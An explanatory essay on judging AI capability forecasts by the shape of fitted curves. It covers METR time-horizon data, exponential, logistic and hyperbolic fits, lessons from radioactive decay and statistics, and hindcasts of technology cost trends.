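# When physics-style arguments from the shape of a curve help or mislead in AI forecasting

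## What it means to forecast from the shape of a curve

To forecast progress in artificial intelligence, people often measure how capable AI systems were on several dates, choose a type of equation that closely fits the measurements, and extend the curve into the future. Demographers, engineers and economists used this method for populations, aircraft speeds and transistor counts long before there was much AI to measure. It works extremely well in parts of physics and has a mixed record elsewhere.

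Several well-known claims about AI rest on a curve of this kind. One is that the length of task an AI system can do doubles every few months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, put the recent pace at about 3.6 months. A common reply is that every exponential becomes an S-curve, so progress must level off. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini holds a cautious version of this view. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), he expects something fundamental to block exponential growth in what language models can do, but admits he has no idea what. Other sceptics, most famously the computer scientist Yann LeCun, argue that errors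 compound, so a model with a small chance of a mistake at each step will almost never get through a long task.

Four terms help in analyzing such claims. The functional form is the type of equation assumed to link two quantities, such as "doubles at regular intervals." The parameters are the numbers in that equation, such as a doubling time of seven months. A mechanism is the process in the world that would make a quantity follow the form. Savings, for example, grow exponentially because the bank pays interest on earlier interest. The domain of validity is the range of conditions over which the form is known to hold. A spring, for example, stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it, up to the weight that bends it out of shape.

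A forecaster can choose a reasonable curve and still get one of its parameters wrong. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra started from a model that could do about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours. If that task length kept doubling at its long-run rate, it would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her guess to 24 hours in case the doubling time had shortened. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she thought her forecasts were much too conservative, because a newer model had already reached about 12 hours (with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66).

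### How physics earns trust in a form

Radioactive decay shows what a well-supported curve looks like. Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy reached its law, as *The true quantum face of the "exponential" decay law* (2016) recounts, by combining measurements with the assumption that decay follows the laws of probability. Suppose that every nucleus in a sample has the same small chance λ of decaying in the next second, whatever its age and whatever its neighbours do. Out of N nuclei, about λN will then decay each second:

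dN/dt = −λN, which gives N(t) = N₀e^(−λt)

Half the nuclei in a radioactive sample decay within one half-life, 0.693/λ, and half of the remainder decay within the next. This exponential decline follows from two assumptions, that each nucleus has a constant chance λ of decaying per unit time and that the nuclei decay independently. Human survival breaks the first assumption because the chance of dying rises with age, so the number of people still alive from a given birth year does not fall exponentially.

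Physicists can also measure the decay constant λ without watching the curve. A gram of uranium-238 contains about 2.5 × 10²¹ atoms, and about 12,400 of them decay each second. Dividing decays per second by atoms gives λ, and hence a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, which is far too long to observe. Someone who fits a curve to past AI progress has no second way to measure the growth rate.

In *Tests of the Exponential Decay Law at Short and Long Times*, Norman, Gazes and colleagues (1987) measured the decay of four samples of manganese-56, which has a half-life of about two and a half hours. The strongest sample was 800 million times as radioactive as the weakest. They measured each one over a different stretch of its life, out to about 45 half-lives, when roughly one nucleus in 35 trillion is left. All four measurements matched the known half-life, and the team found no departure from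 exponential decay.

When measurements depart from the expected curve, physicists have to ask whether the cause lies in the nuclei or in the detectors. Some had reported that decay rates rise and fall by about a tenth of a percent over the year, and suspected that the Sun was the cause. *Evidence against solar influence on nuclear decay constants* (Pommé, Stroh and colleagues, 2016) gathered more than 60 series of measurements from 14 laboratories, some of them running for decades. The yearly variation came from the equipment, since it differed from one instrument to the next and the most stable instruments left room for an effect of at most 0.008 percent.

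The law also has limits, which theory predicted before anyone observed them. Quantum mechanics implies that decay departs from the exponential at very short and very long times. For a typical excited hydrogen atom, the late departure should begin after about 125 lifetimes (a lifetime is 1/λ, or 1.44 half-lives), when practically no excited atoms remain to observe. *Quantum Late-Time Decay and Channel Dependence* (Giacosa, Kolbus and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of the glow of fluorescent dyes, two of which showed a slower, power-law tail after about ten lifetimes. A rival model, the sum of two exponentials, had the same number of parameters but fitted worse. It also gave one dye a second lifetime of 5.1 nanoseconds at one detector and 3.4 at the other, although a true lifetime would have to be the same at both. The cause of the tail in these dyes is still an open question.

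### When the details do not matter

We may never have a theory of AI progress as exact as the theory of radioactive decay, but in some physical systems the shape of a curve doesn't depend on the small-scale details. Physicists call this universality. When water is heated under pressure in a sealed vessel, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks to zero at a critical temperature. A magnet whose atoms can point only up or down loses its magnetism at a critical temperature of its own. Water molecules and magnetic atoms have almost nothing in common, yet close to the critical point the density difference and the magnetism both shrink in proportion to the same power, about 0.33, of the distance to the critical temperature.

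Universality can be explained by averaging over small blocks of the material near a critical point, then over larger blocks, and so on. Most molecular details matter less with each round of averaging, leaving a few general features, such as the number of dimensions and the range of the forces. The critical temperature still depends on the molecular details and differs from one substance to another. So even where universality holds, it gives only the shape of the curve, and the location of the critical point has to be measured.

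Anyone who extends a smooth curve of AI progress without asking which companies, chips or training methods produced it relies on something similar. The idea could be right, since many separate improvements might average out into steady growth, but nobody has shown that they do. That would take an argument that the details average out and leave a single form with a stable growth rate, and the growth rate of task lengths has not been stable. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a blog post by foxphilip, suggests that it sped up in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step. If so, a change in training method altered the curve, even though training methods are among the details that should have averaged out.

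Sceptics have no law to support them either. Carlini points out that physics explains why neither a tower nor a hot-air balloon can reach the Moon, but that no comparable law limits language models.

### The forms and their equations

Most of the arguments use one of six forms. In the table, x is the quantity that changes, t is time, and the other letters are parameters unless otherwise noted.

| Form | Equation | Typical mechanism | Picture |
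|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | x = x₀e^(rt) | Growth in proportion to what already exists | Doubles at regular intervals |
| Logistic (S-curve) | x = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) | Proportional growth that uses up something limited | Takes off, slows after half the ceiling K, levels off |
| Hyperbolic | x = C / (T − t) | Growth that also speeds up its own growth rate | Each doubling is quicker than the last, with infinity at date T |
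| Power law | y = ax^k | The same proportional response at every size | Ten times the x always multiplies y by the same factor |
| Exponential decay | p = (1 − h)^n, close to e^(−hn) for small h | A constant chance h of failure at each of n steps | Loses the same fraction at every step |
| Threshold | y near zero while x < c, large once x > c | A process that sustains itself only above some minimum | Almost nothing, then a great deal |

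The first three differ in how the speed of growth depends on the current size, x. If the speed is rx, growth is exponential. If it is rx(1 − x/K), growth is logistic, and while x is much smaller than K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. If it is kx², growth is hyperbolic, and the equation gives an infinite value at a definite date, called a finite-time singularity. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being valid before that date.

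The compounding-error argument uses the table's version of the exponential decay equation, where h is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next step given no failure so far. At a hazard rate of 1 percent, a system gets through 100 steps without a failure about 37 percent of the time, provided that the rate stays constant and no step can repair an earlier one. Radioactive nuclei meet conditions like these, but researchers dispute whether AI systems do.

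An epidemic is the usual example of a threshold. An outbreak spreads if each case infects more than one other person on average and dies out if each infects fewer than one, so a small change in behaviour around that value has a very large effect.

### Logarithmic axes

Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 100 to 200. The next table shows three invented quantities that all start at 1. The number in brackets is how many doublings each has had so far, which is its height on a logarithmic axis.

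| Time | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 32 | Hyperbolic, infinite at time 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| 2 | 4 (2) | 3.7 (1.9) | 1.2 (0.3) |
| 4 | 16 (4) | 10.9 (3.4) | 1.6 (0.7) |
| 6 | 64 (6) | 21.6 (4.4) | 2.2 (1.1) |
| 8 | 256 (8) | 28.5 (4.8) | 3.7 (1.9) |
| 10 | 1,024 (10) | 31.1 (5.0) | 11 (3.5) |

The exponential's bracketed numbers increase by the same amount each time, so they plot as a straight line. The logistic bends downwards and the hyperbolic curve bends upwards. A power law plots as a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic.

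Logarithmic axes also make large errors look small. METR (2026) puts the usual uncertainty in its measurements of task length at about a factor of two in each direction, which is only one doubling up or down on the chart. If the quantity doubles every seven months, a twofold error in today's level shifts every predicted date by only seven months. An error in the doubling time matters far more. Over three years, doubling every seven months multiplies a quantity by about 35, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by about 1,000.

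### Two measures of AI

Two quantities supply most of the curves in the debate. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. To estimate it, Kwa and colleagues first timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took seconds, such as picking out a certain type of file from a list of four, and the longest took many hours. They then ran each AI system about eight times on each task and fitted this equation:

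chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the system's time horizon, β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half. The function σ is a logistic curve, but it describes one system's success across tasks of different lengths and has no bearing on whether progress over the years is logistic. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50 percent and about 15 minutes at 80 percent. These figures measure how long the tasks take people, and the system often works faster.

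Pretraining loss is a language model's average error in predicting the next word or word fragment across a large body of text. If the model gave probability p to the one that actually came next, its error at that point is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of e², or about 7.4, meaning that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 7.4 equally likely continuations. Because no reader could predict every word of ordinary text, the loss on text the model hasn't seen has a floor above zero.

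### Five premises

A forecaster needs five premises to get from a past curve to a claim about the future, and the argument can fail at any of them.

1. The scale is meaningful, so that equal steps on it are equal steps in the thing of interest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten.

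2. The form beats its rivals on past data. The dye experiment met this standard by fitting two forms and showing where one of them broke down. A line that looks straight on a logarithmic chart does not meet it until someone has tried the alternatives.

3. Some mechanism would produce the form. For exponential growth in AI, Carlini's candidate is a technology that helps to improve itself. Chip makers needed something close to 5-nanometre technology in order to reach 3, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its r1 model on problems that an earlier model had answered correctly.

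4. There is reason to think that the mechanism will persist. Carlini's warning here is the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget rose tenfold in three years from 1958 and fourfold in the next four, then fell by half within another five. Anyone who extended the line of achievements from the 1960s was extending a line of spending without knowing it.

5. The quantity on the chart is linked to the outcome that matters. The writer Ramez Naam disputes this link for time horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR itself found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software.

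Pessimistic forecasts need the same five premises. Anyone who predicts an S-curve has to explain what sets the ceiling and why it is near enough to matter. Carlini expects a barrier but concedes that he cannot explain this, so his expectation lacks a mechanism, though it may still be correct.

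## What the data can settle about a curve's shape

Past measurements bear directly on two of the five premises: whether the scale is meaningful, and whether the chosen form fits better than the other candidates. In the debate about AI, the main candidates are the exponential and the logistic curve.

### How far a logistic curve falls below an exponential

Far below its ceiling K, the logistic curve x = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) follows the exponential E = K e^(r(t − t₀)). Replacing e^(−r(t − t₀)) with K/E gives

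x = K / (1 + K/E), which rearranges to x = E(1 − x/K)

The logistic falls below its matching exponential by exactly x/K, the fraction of the ceiling it has reached, so at a tenth of the ceiling it is 10 percent lower. If a forecaster starts both curves at the same value x₀, the gap is (x − x₀)/(K − x₀), which is nearly the same once x is well above x₀.

The next table converts the gap into doublings, as it appears on a logarithmic chart, and into the logistic's time lag if the quantity doubles every seven months.

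| Fraction of the ceiling reached | Gap in doublings | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 3 days |
| 10% | 0.15 | 1 month |
| 25% | 0.4 | 3 months |
| 50% | 1 | 7 months |
| 80% | 2.3 | 16 months |

Nobody would notice a one-month delay, because AI companies release their main models several months apart. The visible gap is even smaller, because a forecaster doesn't know the matching exponential and has to fit one to the same points. The fitted exponential grows a little more slowly than the matching one, which hides part of the difference.

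### What the error bars allow

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model that upset Cotra's January forecast, has a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If 12 hours is exactly right and horizons follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 120 hours, the exponential that matches the curve's early growth is now at 13.3 hours, too close for this measurement to tell the two apart. If the ceiling is only 15 hours, the model is already at 80 percent of it, but the matching exponential is at 60 hours, which is still inside the interval.

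A series of measurements narrows the options more than a single one can. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026, which rules out a ceiling as low as 15 hours. A forecaster in March could not have ruled it out from one measurement.

The interval is so wide because few of METR's tasks were too hard for the model. According to Cotra, METR's collection held 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. In January METR (2026) reported that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

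The equation that turns successes and failures into a horizon adds further uncertainty, which Alexander Barry examined in a March 2026 analysis for METR. The standard logistic equation implies that a strong system almost never fails a very short task. Real systems occasionally do, so the fitted curve flattens to allow for those failures, which moves its 50 percent point towards longer tasks. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

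Using other reasonable equations lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent. Leaving out METR's public tasks lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Each of these choices can move the estimate by more than the 10 percent gap between an exponential and a logistic curve that has reached a tenth of its ceiling.

### Why a high R² proves little

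Kwa and colleagues reported that an exponential fits their time horizons with an R² of 0.98, meaning that the curve accounts for 98% of the variation in the data. This is weaker support for the exponential than it sounds, because horizons have grown from seconds to hours since 2019, and almost any steadily rising curve accounts for most of a change that large.

R² can be high even when the fitted curve has the wrong form, as an invented example shows. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,024 climbs from 1 to 512, its inflection point, over ten equal intervals. An exponential fitted to the eleven values, as a straight line through their logarithms, has an R² of 0.996, higher than METR's exponential achieved on real data. Yet by the last of these values, the percentage growth rate has already fallen by half. Five intervals later, the exponential predicts about 16,500, while the logistic curve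 has reached only 993.

R² is more useful for rejecting a form than for confirming one, since a low value shows that the form fits badly. To choose between two forms that both fit well, one has to compare their errors on the same data, and the result depends on the error measure.

### Raw values or logarithms

Most fitting methods pick the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors. Suppose a curve puts a 12-hour horizon 20 percent too high and a one-minute horizon five times too high. The errors are 144 minutes and 4 minutes, so the 12-hour error counts about 1,300 times as much after squaring. If the forecaster takes logarithms first, the errors depend on ratios, and the fivefold error counts about 78 times as much as the 20 percent one.

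Fitting a curve to the logarithms of the data and fitting it to the raw values are both legitimate, but they are useful for different questions. Logarithms suit errors that are proportional to the size of the measurement, such as METR's, which it usually gives as a factor of two in each direction. A fit to raw values depends almost entirely on the last few systems, which also have the widest uncertainty intervals.

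An exchange on LessWrong, an online forum, turned on this choice. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a contributor who writes as Valentin2026 tried a form suggested by condensed matter physics, in which some quantities grow without limit as a material approaches a critical point:

H = C / (t_S − t)^q

Here H is the time horizon, t_S is the date at which it becomes infinite, and q sets how abruptly it does so. With q = 1 the curve is an ordinary hyperbola, and its mean squared error was a third of the exponential's. Larger values of q fitted even better. The fitted t_S was early November 2025 for q = 1, May 2026 for q = 2 and mid-November 2026 for q = 3. All three dates have passed, and horizons are still finite.

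Another contributor, gjm, read the code and found that Valentin2026 had fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, but had compared the two curves by their squared errors on the raw horizons. This favoured the hyperbola, since its fit had minimised those errors. When gjm fitted both curves to the raw horizons, the exponential had a total error of 0.107, against 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. (In a longer post, gjm gives the hyperbola's error as 0.209, a larger gap.) The exponential's error had been 1.29 under the original method, so changing the fitting method alone cut it to a twelfth. The exponential also fitted better when gjm fitted both curves to logarithms. Valentin2026 accepted the correction and edited the post to say so.

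The exponential won this comparison, but gjm did not take that as proof that growth is exponential. A double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows, looked almost identical to the exponential and had a similar error, but predicted much faster growth. An S-shaped curve had a lower error, partly because it has more parameters, and predicted much slower growth. Comparisons of a sigmoid with METR's trend can have the same problem of mismatched methods. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) report a far smaller squared error for a sigmoid than for METR's exponential, but acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable.

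A fairer comparison fits every form by one method and scores it on results held back from the fit. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, did this for four shapes: a steady exponential, two forms that allow growth to accelerate, and an S-curve. The scores were too close to tell the shapes apart, even with older models added. But the forecasts differed widely. The average forecast for when AI systems will complete month-long tasks half the time was September 2028 under the exponential, and November 2027 or January 2028 under the accelerating forms. Under the S-curve, they almost never reach that level. Moss also tried a form with a finite-time singularity, and the data barely moved the singularity's date from the one assumed at the start.

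*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also argues on theoretical grounds that, without strong assumptions about the curve's form, measurements over a limited stretch can neither confirm nor rule out explosive growth. Physicists could test radioactive decay well because they could follow it through 45 half-lives. METR's tasks run from one second to less than 30 hours, which is under 17 doublings, and the error bars are widest for the recent doublings, which matter most for choosing a form.

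### A recipe for testing a claimed form

Statisticians have faced the same difficulty with power laws, which researchers in many fields have claimed to find in city sizes, earthquakes and power cuts. In a power-law distribution, the probability of a value x is proportional to x^(−α), so very large values are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) became a standard guide to testing such claims. Before then, researchers had long relied on plotting the data on two logarithmic axes, seeing a straight line and measuring its slope.

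Clauset and colleagues tested that habit on data with a known exponent. They drew 10,000 numbers from a true power law with α = 2.5 and fitted a line to the histogram by least squares. Depending on how they grouped the numbers, the estimates ranged from about 1.2 to 1.5, with margins of error too small to reveal the mistake. An error of this size matters a great deal in the tail, because about one value in 1,000 is more than 100 times the minimum when α = 2.5, compared with one in ten when α = 1.5. Lines fitted to cumulative totals did much better, giving between 2.4 and 2.6. The paper recommends maximum likelihood, which picks the α that makes the observed data most probable, and which gave 2.50 and 2.49.

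Their recipe has three steps:

1. Estimate the parameters, including the smallest value above which the power law holds. Few real quantities follow one over their whole range, so this step amounts to finding the domain of validity.
2. Check whether the form is plausible at all. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and see how often they stray from it at least as far as the real data do. If that happens in a tenth of cases or fewer, reject the power law.
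3. Compare the power law with other forms, such as an exponential or a log-normal (a distribution whose logarithm is a bell curve), by asking which makes the data more probable and whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

Fitting always returns a best power law, even for data that follow something else, so the second step tests whether the data are consistent with that fit. Several forms can pass this test, so the third step compares the power law with alternatives. Clauset and colleagues applied the recipe to 24 data sets that others had thought might follow power laws. Some were consistent with a power law, and the recipe ruled it out for others. Even when the data pass, a researcher can normally conclude only that they are consistent with a power law.

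The same steps work for growth over time. Moss's comparison corresponds to the third step, and it ended in a draw. If Valentin2026 and gjm had started from one agreed measure of error, as the steps require, the hyperbola would never have appeared to win.

### Changing the shape by relabelling the axis

All these tests depend on the choice of vertical scale. If the axis has no natural unit, relabeling it can turn one form into another without changing any facts about the systems. The table shows five invented AI systems, released at equal intervals, on four scales.

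| Date | Time horizon h, in hours | Doublings so far | Test score, h/(h + 16) | Index, 10/(10 − doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 6% | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 20% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 50% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 64 | 6 | 80% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 256 | 8 | 94% | 5 |

The horizon grows exponentially, the count of doublings grows linearly, the test score follows a logistic curve, and the index follows a hyperbola that becomes infinite at date 5. All four scales rank the systems the same way. So if we can use a scale only to rank systems, we can say that AI is improving but not whether it is improving exponentially, levelling off or heading for infinity.

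A percentage score on a test must flatten near 100 percent, and the shape of its rise depends on how many easy and hard questions the designers included. A count of radioactive nuclei does not have this problem, because 200 nuclei are twice as many as 100. Human working time is a better unit than a test score, since two hours are twice as long as one. This is the main reason METR's chart, which uses working time, is better evidence than a chart of scores.

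The data still leave some choices open, such as how to define the quantity being measured. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the METR data, argues that a fixed 50 percent success rate is an odd standard for comparing AI with people, because people also fail long tasks. The post instead defines the horizon as the longest task length at which an AI system is more reliable than the people METR timed. On that definition the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50 percent horizon over the same period. Both horizons are measured in hours, and the difference in doubling time comes entirely from the definition.

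### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Even one agreed definition does not make equal steps on the scale equally hard, as the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows. Nguyen and Fithian found it with item-response theory, the branch of statistics that exam boards use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. In their main model, the chance p that an AI system succeeds at a task depends on the system's ability α and the task's difficulty θ:

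log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

The quantity p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, and β is the same for every system. METR's method in effect assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve that can rise quickly, slowly or hardly at all, but never fall. They also allowed for tasks of the same length differing in difficulty, and for repeated attempts at a task tending to succeed or fail together. In the real data, 83 percent of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if attempts were independent.

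Outside the flat stretch, the fitted curve is close to METR's straight line. To test whether the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on those families. The new model was more accurate than the straight line on all 12 of their measures, though most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the two methods give nearly the same results.

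This changes how to read the middle of METR's chart. The new horizon estimates for some GPT-4-era systems fall outside METR's original 95 percent intervals. A system with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon at tasks of any length. A horizon can therefore rise quickly across the flat stretch while ability improves at its usual pace.

The trend is still upward after the correction. The model also gives each system an ability α, which is measured in odds rather than human time. Raising α by 1 multiplies the odds of success on every task by about 2.7. Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted this scale to fit METR's chart as closely as possible, and the two series almost matched, with an R² of 0.996. R² is a weak test here too, but the abilities are visibly closer to METR's points than the model's own time horizons are. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that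 METR's time horizons may actually measure general ability on these tasks.

If ability rises linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon, exponential growth in horizons is also straight-line growth in ability, and the choice between the two descriptions is partly a matter of labeling. The odds scale is no more fundamental than the time scale, because it assumes that success follows the logistic equation above. But a trend that looks regular on both scales is harder to dismiss as an artifact of either one.

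METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, so forecasts about month-long or year-long tasks depend on the relation between time and difficulty holding where nobody has measured it. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same line, since difficulty could flatten again or rise more steeply. If it flattened, horizons would grow quickly with little change in ability, and a forecaster who looked only at horizons would wrongly conclude that ability was accelerating.

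### Levels are uncertain, growth rates less so

The human times behind the scale are rough. In Barry's analysis for METR, a single person's time on a task was within about a factor of three of the true length in 80 percent of cases, and a researcher's estimate was within a factor of four. The times for the longest tasks are probably too high, because an unusually long time is often partly measurement error. One correction for this would cut the horizons of leading models by about 30 percent, but Barry could not rule out any cut from zero to 60 percent.

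METR's time horizon estimates treated each task's human time as exactly known and ignored failed attempts by people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) revisited both choices. Including uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals on the horizons by 14 percent, and counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

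Multiplying every horizon by the same number raises or lowers the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Errors that affect all tasks alike therefore cannot change the doubling time, but errors that grow with task length can. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short for an ordinary professional, and the true horizons of the strongest AI systems would be longer than METR's figures.

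Suppose METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are right for one-minute tasks but too short by a factor of 2.3 for 16-hour tasks, with the error growing by the same factor at each doubling of task length. Growth from one minute to 16 hours would then be about 11 doublings instead of the 10 METR counts, and a doubling time of seven months would become about 6.2 months. Over the recent stretch from one hour to 16 hours, the count would rise from 4 doublings to about 4.5. Checking whether the bias exists would require METR's records of who attempted which task, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR to provide.

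## Exponential trends in older technologies

We can't yet tell from measurements of AI which curve progress is following, but people have extended exponential curves for other technologies for decades, and we can check how accurate their forecasts were. The famous successes and failures are a poor sample because they became famous by being extreme. Researchers have therefore run hindcasts, in which they fit a method to a technology's early data, forecast the later years and compare the forecasts with what happened. Most of these tests concern the cost of making one unit of a product.

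### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Ten years later he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years in the 1980s. Researchers who study technology now use "Moore's law" for a broader claim, that the cost c of a technology falls by the same percentage every year:

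c = c₀e^(−μt)

The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found a different regularity in 1936. Each time the total number of aircraft ever built doubled, the cost of building one fell by roughly the same fraction:

c = c₁X^(−w)

Here X is cumulative production, and w determines how much the cost falls each time X doubles. If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent. The usual explanation is that firms learn by doing. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright considered only cheaper manufacture of a fixed design, and later researchers extended his law to products whose designs kept changing. The cost of Ford's Model T also followed Wright's law quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

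Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast whenever cumulative production grows exponentially. If X = e^(gt), Wright's equation becomes c = c₁e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with μ = wg. For example, if cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by about 10.6 percent a year.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production stops growing. In the same example, the latest year's output is about 29 percent of everything ever made. If output stays at that level, the next doubling of the total takes 3.4 years instead of two, the one after it 6.8 years, and the one after that 13.7. Under Wright's law, costs therefore fall more and more slowly, while under Moore's law they keep falling by 10.6 percent a year.

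Past data rarely show which law is right. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) proved in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that if production grows at a constant rate, forecasts from the two laws have the same expected error. Wright's law has a clear advantage only when production growth varies a lot from year to year, because forecasters can then measure precisely how cost responds to that growth. Growth was too smooth for this in most of the 51 products they studied. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because lower prices increase sales as well as resulting from them.

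Charts that plot AI progress against calendar time have the same ambiguity. AI developers have been using rapidly growing amounts of computing power. If progress depends on that growth rather than on the passing of time, it will slow when the growth does.

### What the hindcasts found

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production data on 62 technologies, covering 10 to 39 years each. For every possible past year, they fitted six formulas to the data up to that year and forecast the years that followed. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Each technology's measured rate of cost decline, μ, was also close to wg, the product of its Wright's law exponent and the growth rate of its production, as it should be if production grows exponentially.

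One of the six formulas combined the two laws. It fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison. Formulas with too many parameters for a short series usually have this problem. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining formulas, so the choice among them mattered little.

The errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues applied Moore's law to data ending in 2009 and forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two in either direction. They forecast 2 cents for 2030, with a typical error of about a factor of five.

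Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why errors grow this way. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

In this equation μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for an improving technology, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. If cost simply scattered around a fixed line, a bad year would have no lasting effect. In a random walk the shock stays, so the forecast starts from today's cost and not from the old trend line. When the forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error is

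K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from τ years of new shocks, which add up, and the second from error in the estimated growth rate μ. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and its error repeats every year, so over τ years the error is multiplied by τ and its variance by τ². The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record. For longer forecasts, most of the error comes from the growth rate. With a record of five yearly changes and a 20-year forecast, the terms are 20 and 80.

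Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. Each forecast used only six years of data and reached up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected, which suggested that good and bad years tend to come in runs. They added a parameter for this correlation and set it to 0.63, the value that best matched the errors. The revised formula therefore matches the overall size of the errors partly because it was fitted to them, though a single value had to work for all 20 forecast lengths. The average correlation measured in individual technologies was only about 0.25, too low to explain the errors. The measurements may be unreliable on such short series, or trends may change in ways that the model leaves out.

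Forecasts of up to 11 years showed no detectable bias. At longer spans, real progress was slightly slower than the forecasts.

The method's forecast for solar modules is quite uncertain despite a long record. Prices had been falling by about 10 percent a year, K was 0.15, and the record covered 33 yearly changes. The price was $0.82 per watt in 2013, so the trend gives about $0.15 in 2030. One standard deviation is a factor of 2.8 in either direction. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5 percent chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

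Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, applied the same approach to Wright's law and tested it on solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside the 95 percent intervals. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate, and their intervals were wide because the data were few and erratic. These tests used the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would also have had to predict.

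The method still did much better on solar power than the models that advise governments. Way and colleagues gathered 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 percent a year and none reached 6 percent, but costs actually fell 15 percent a year. Many of the models assumed a minimum cost, and solar fell below several of these minimums. Official forecasts also kept expecting solar installations to level off. Wagenvoort (2026) writes in *A brief exploration of S-curves* that energy forecasts in general systematically underestimated the technologies most important for cutting emissions.

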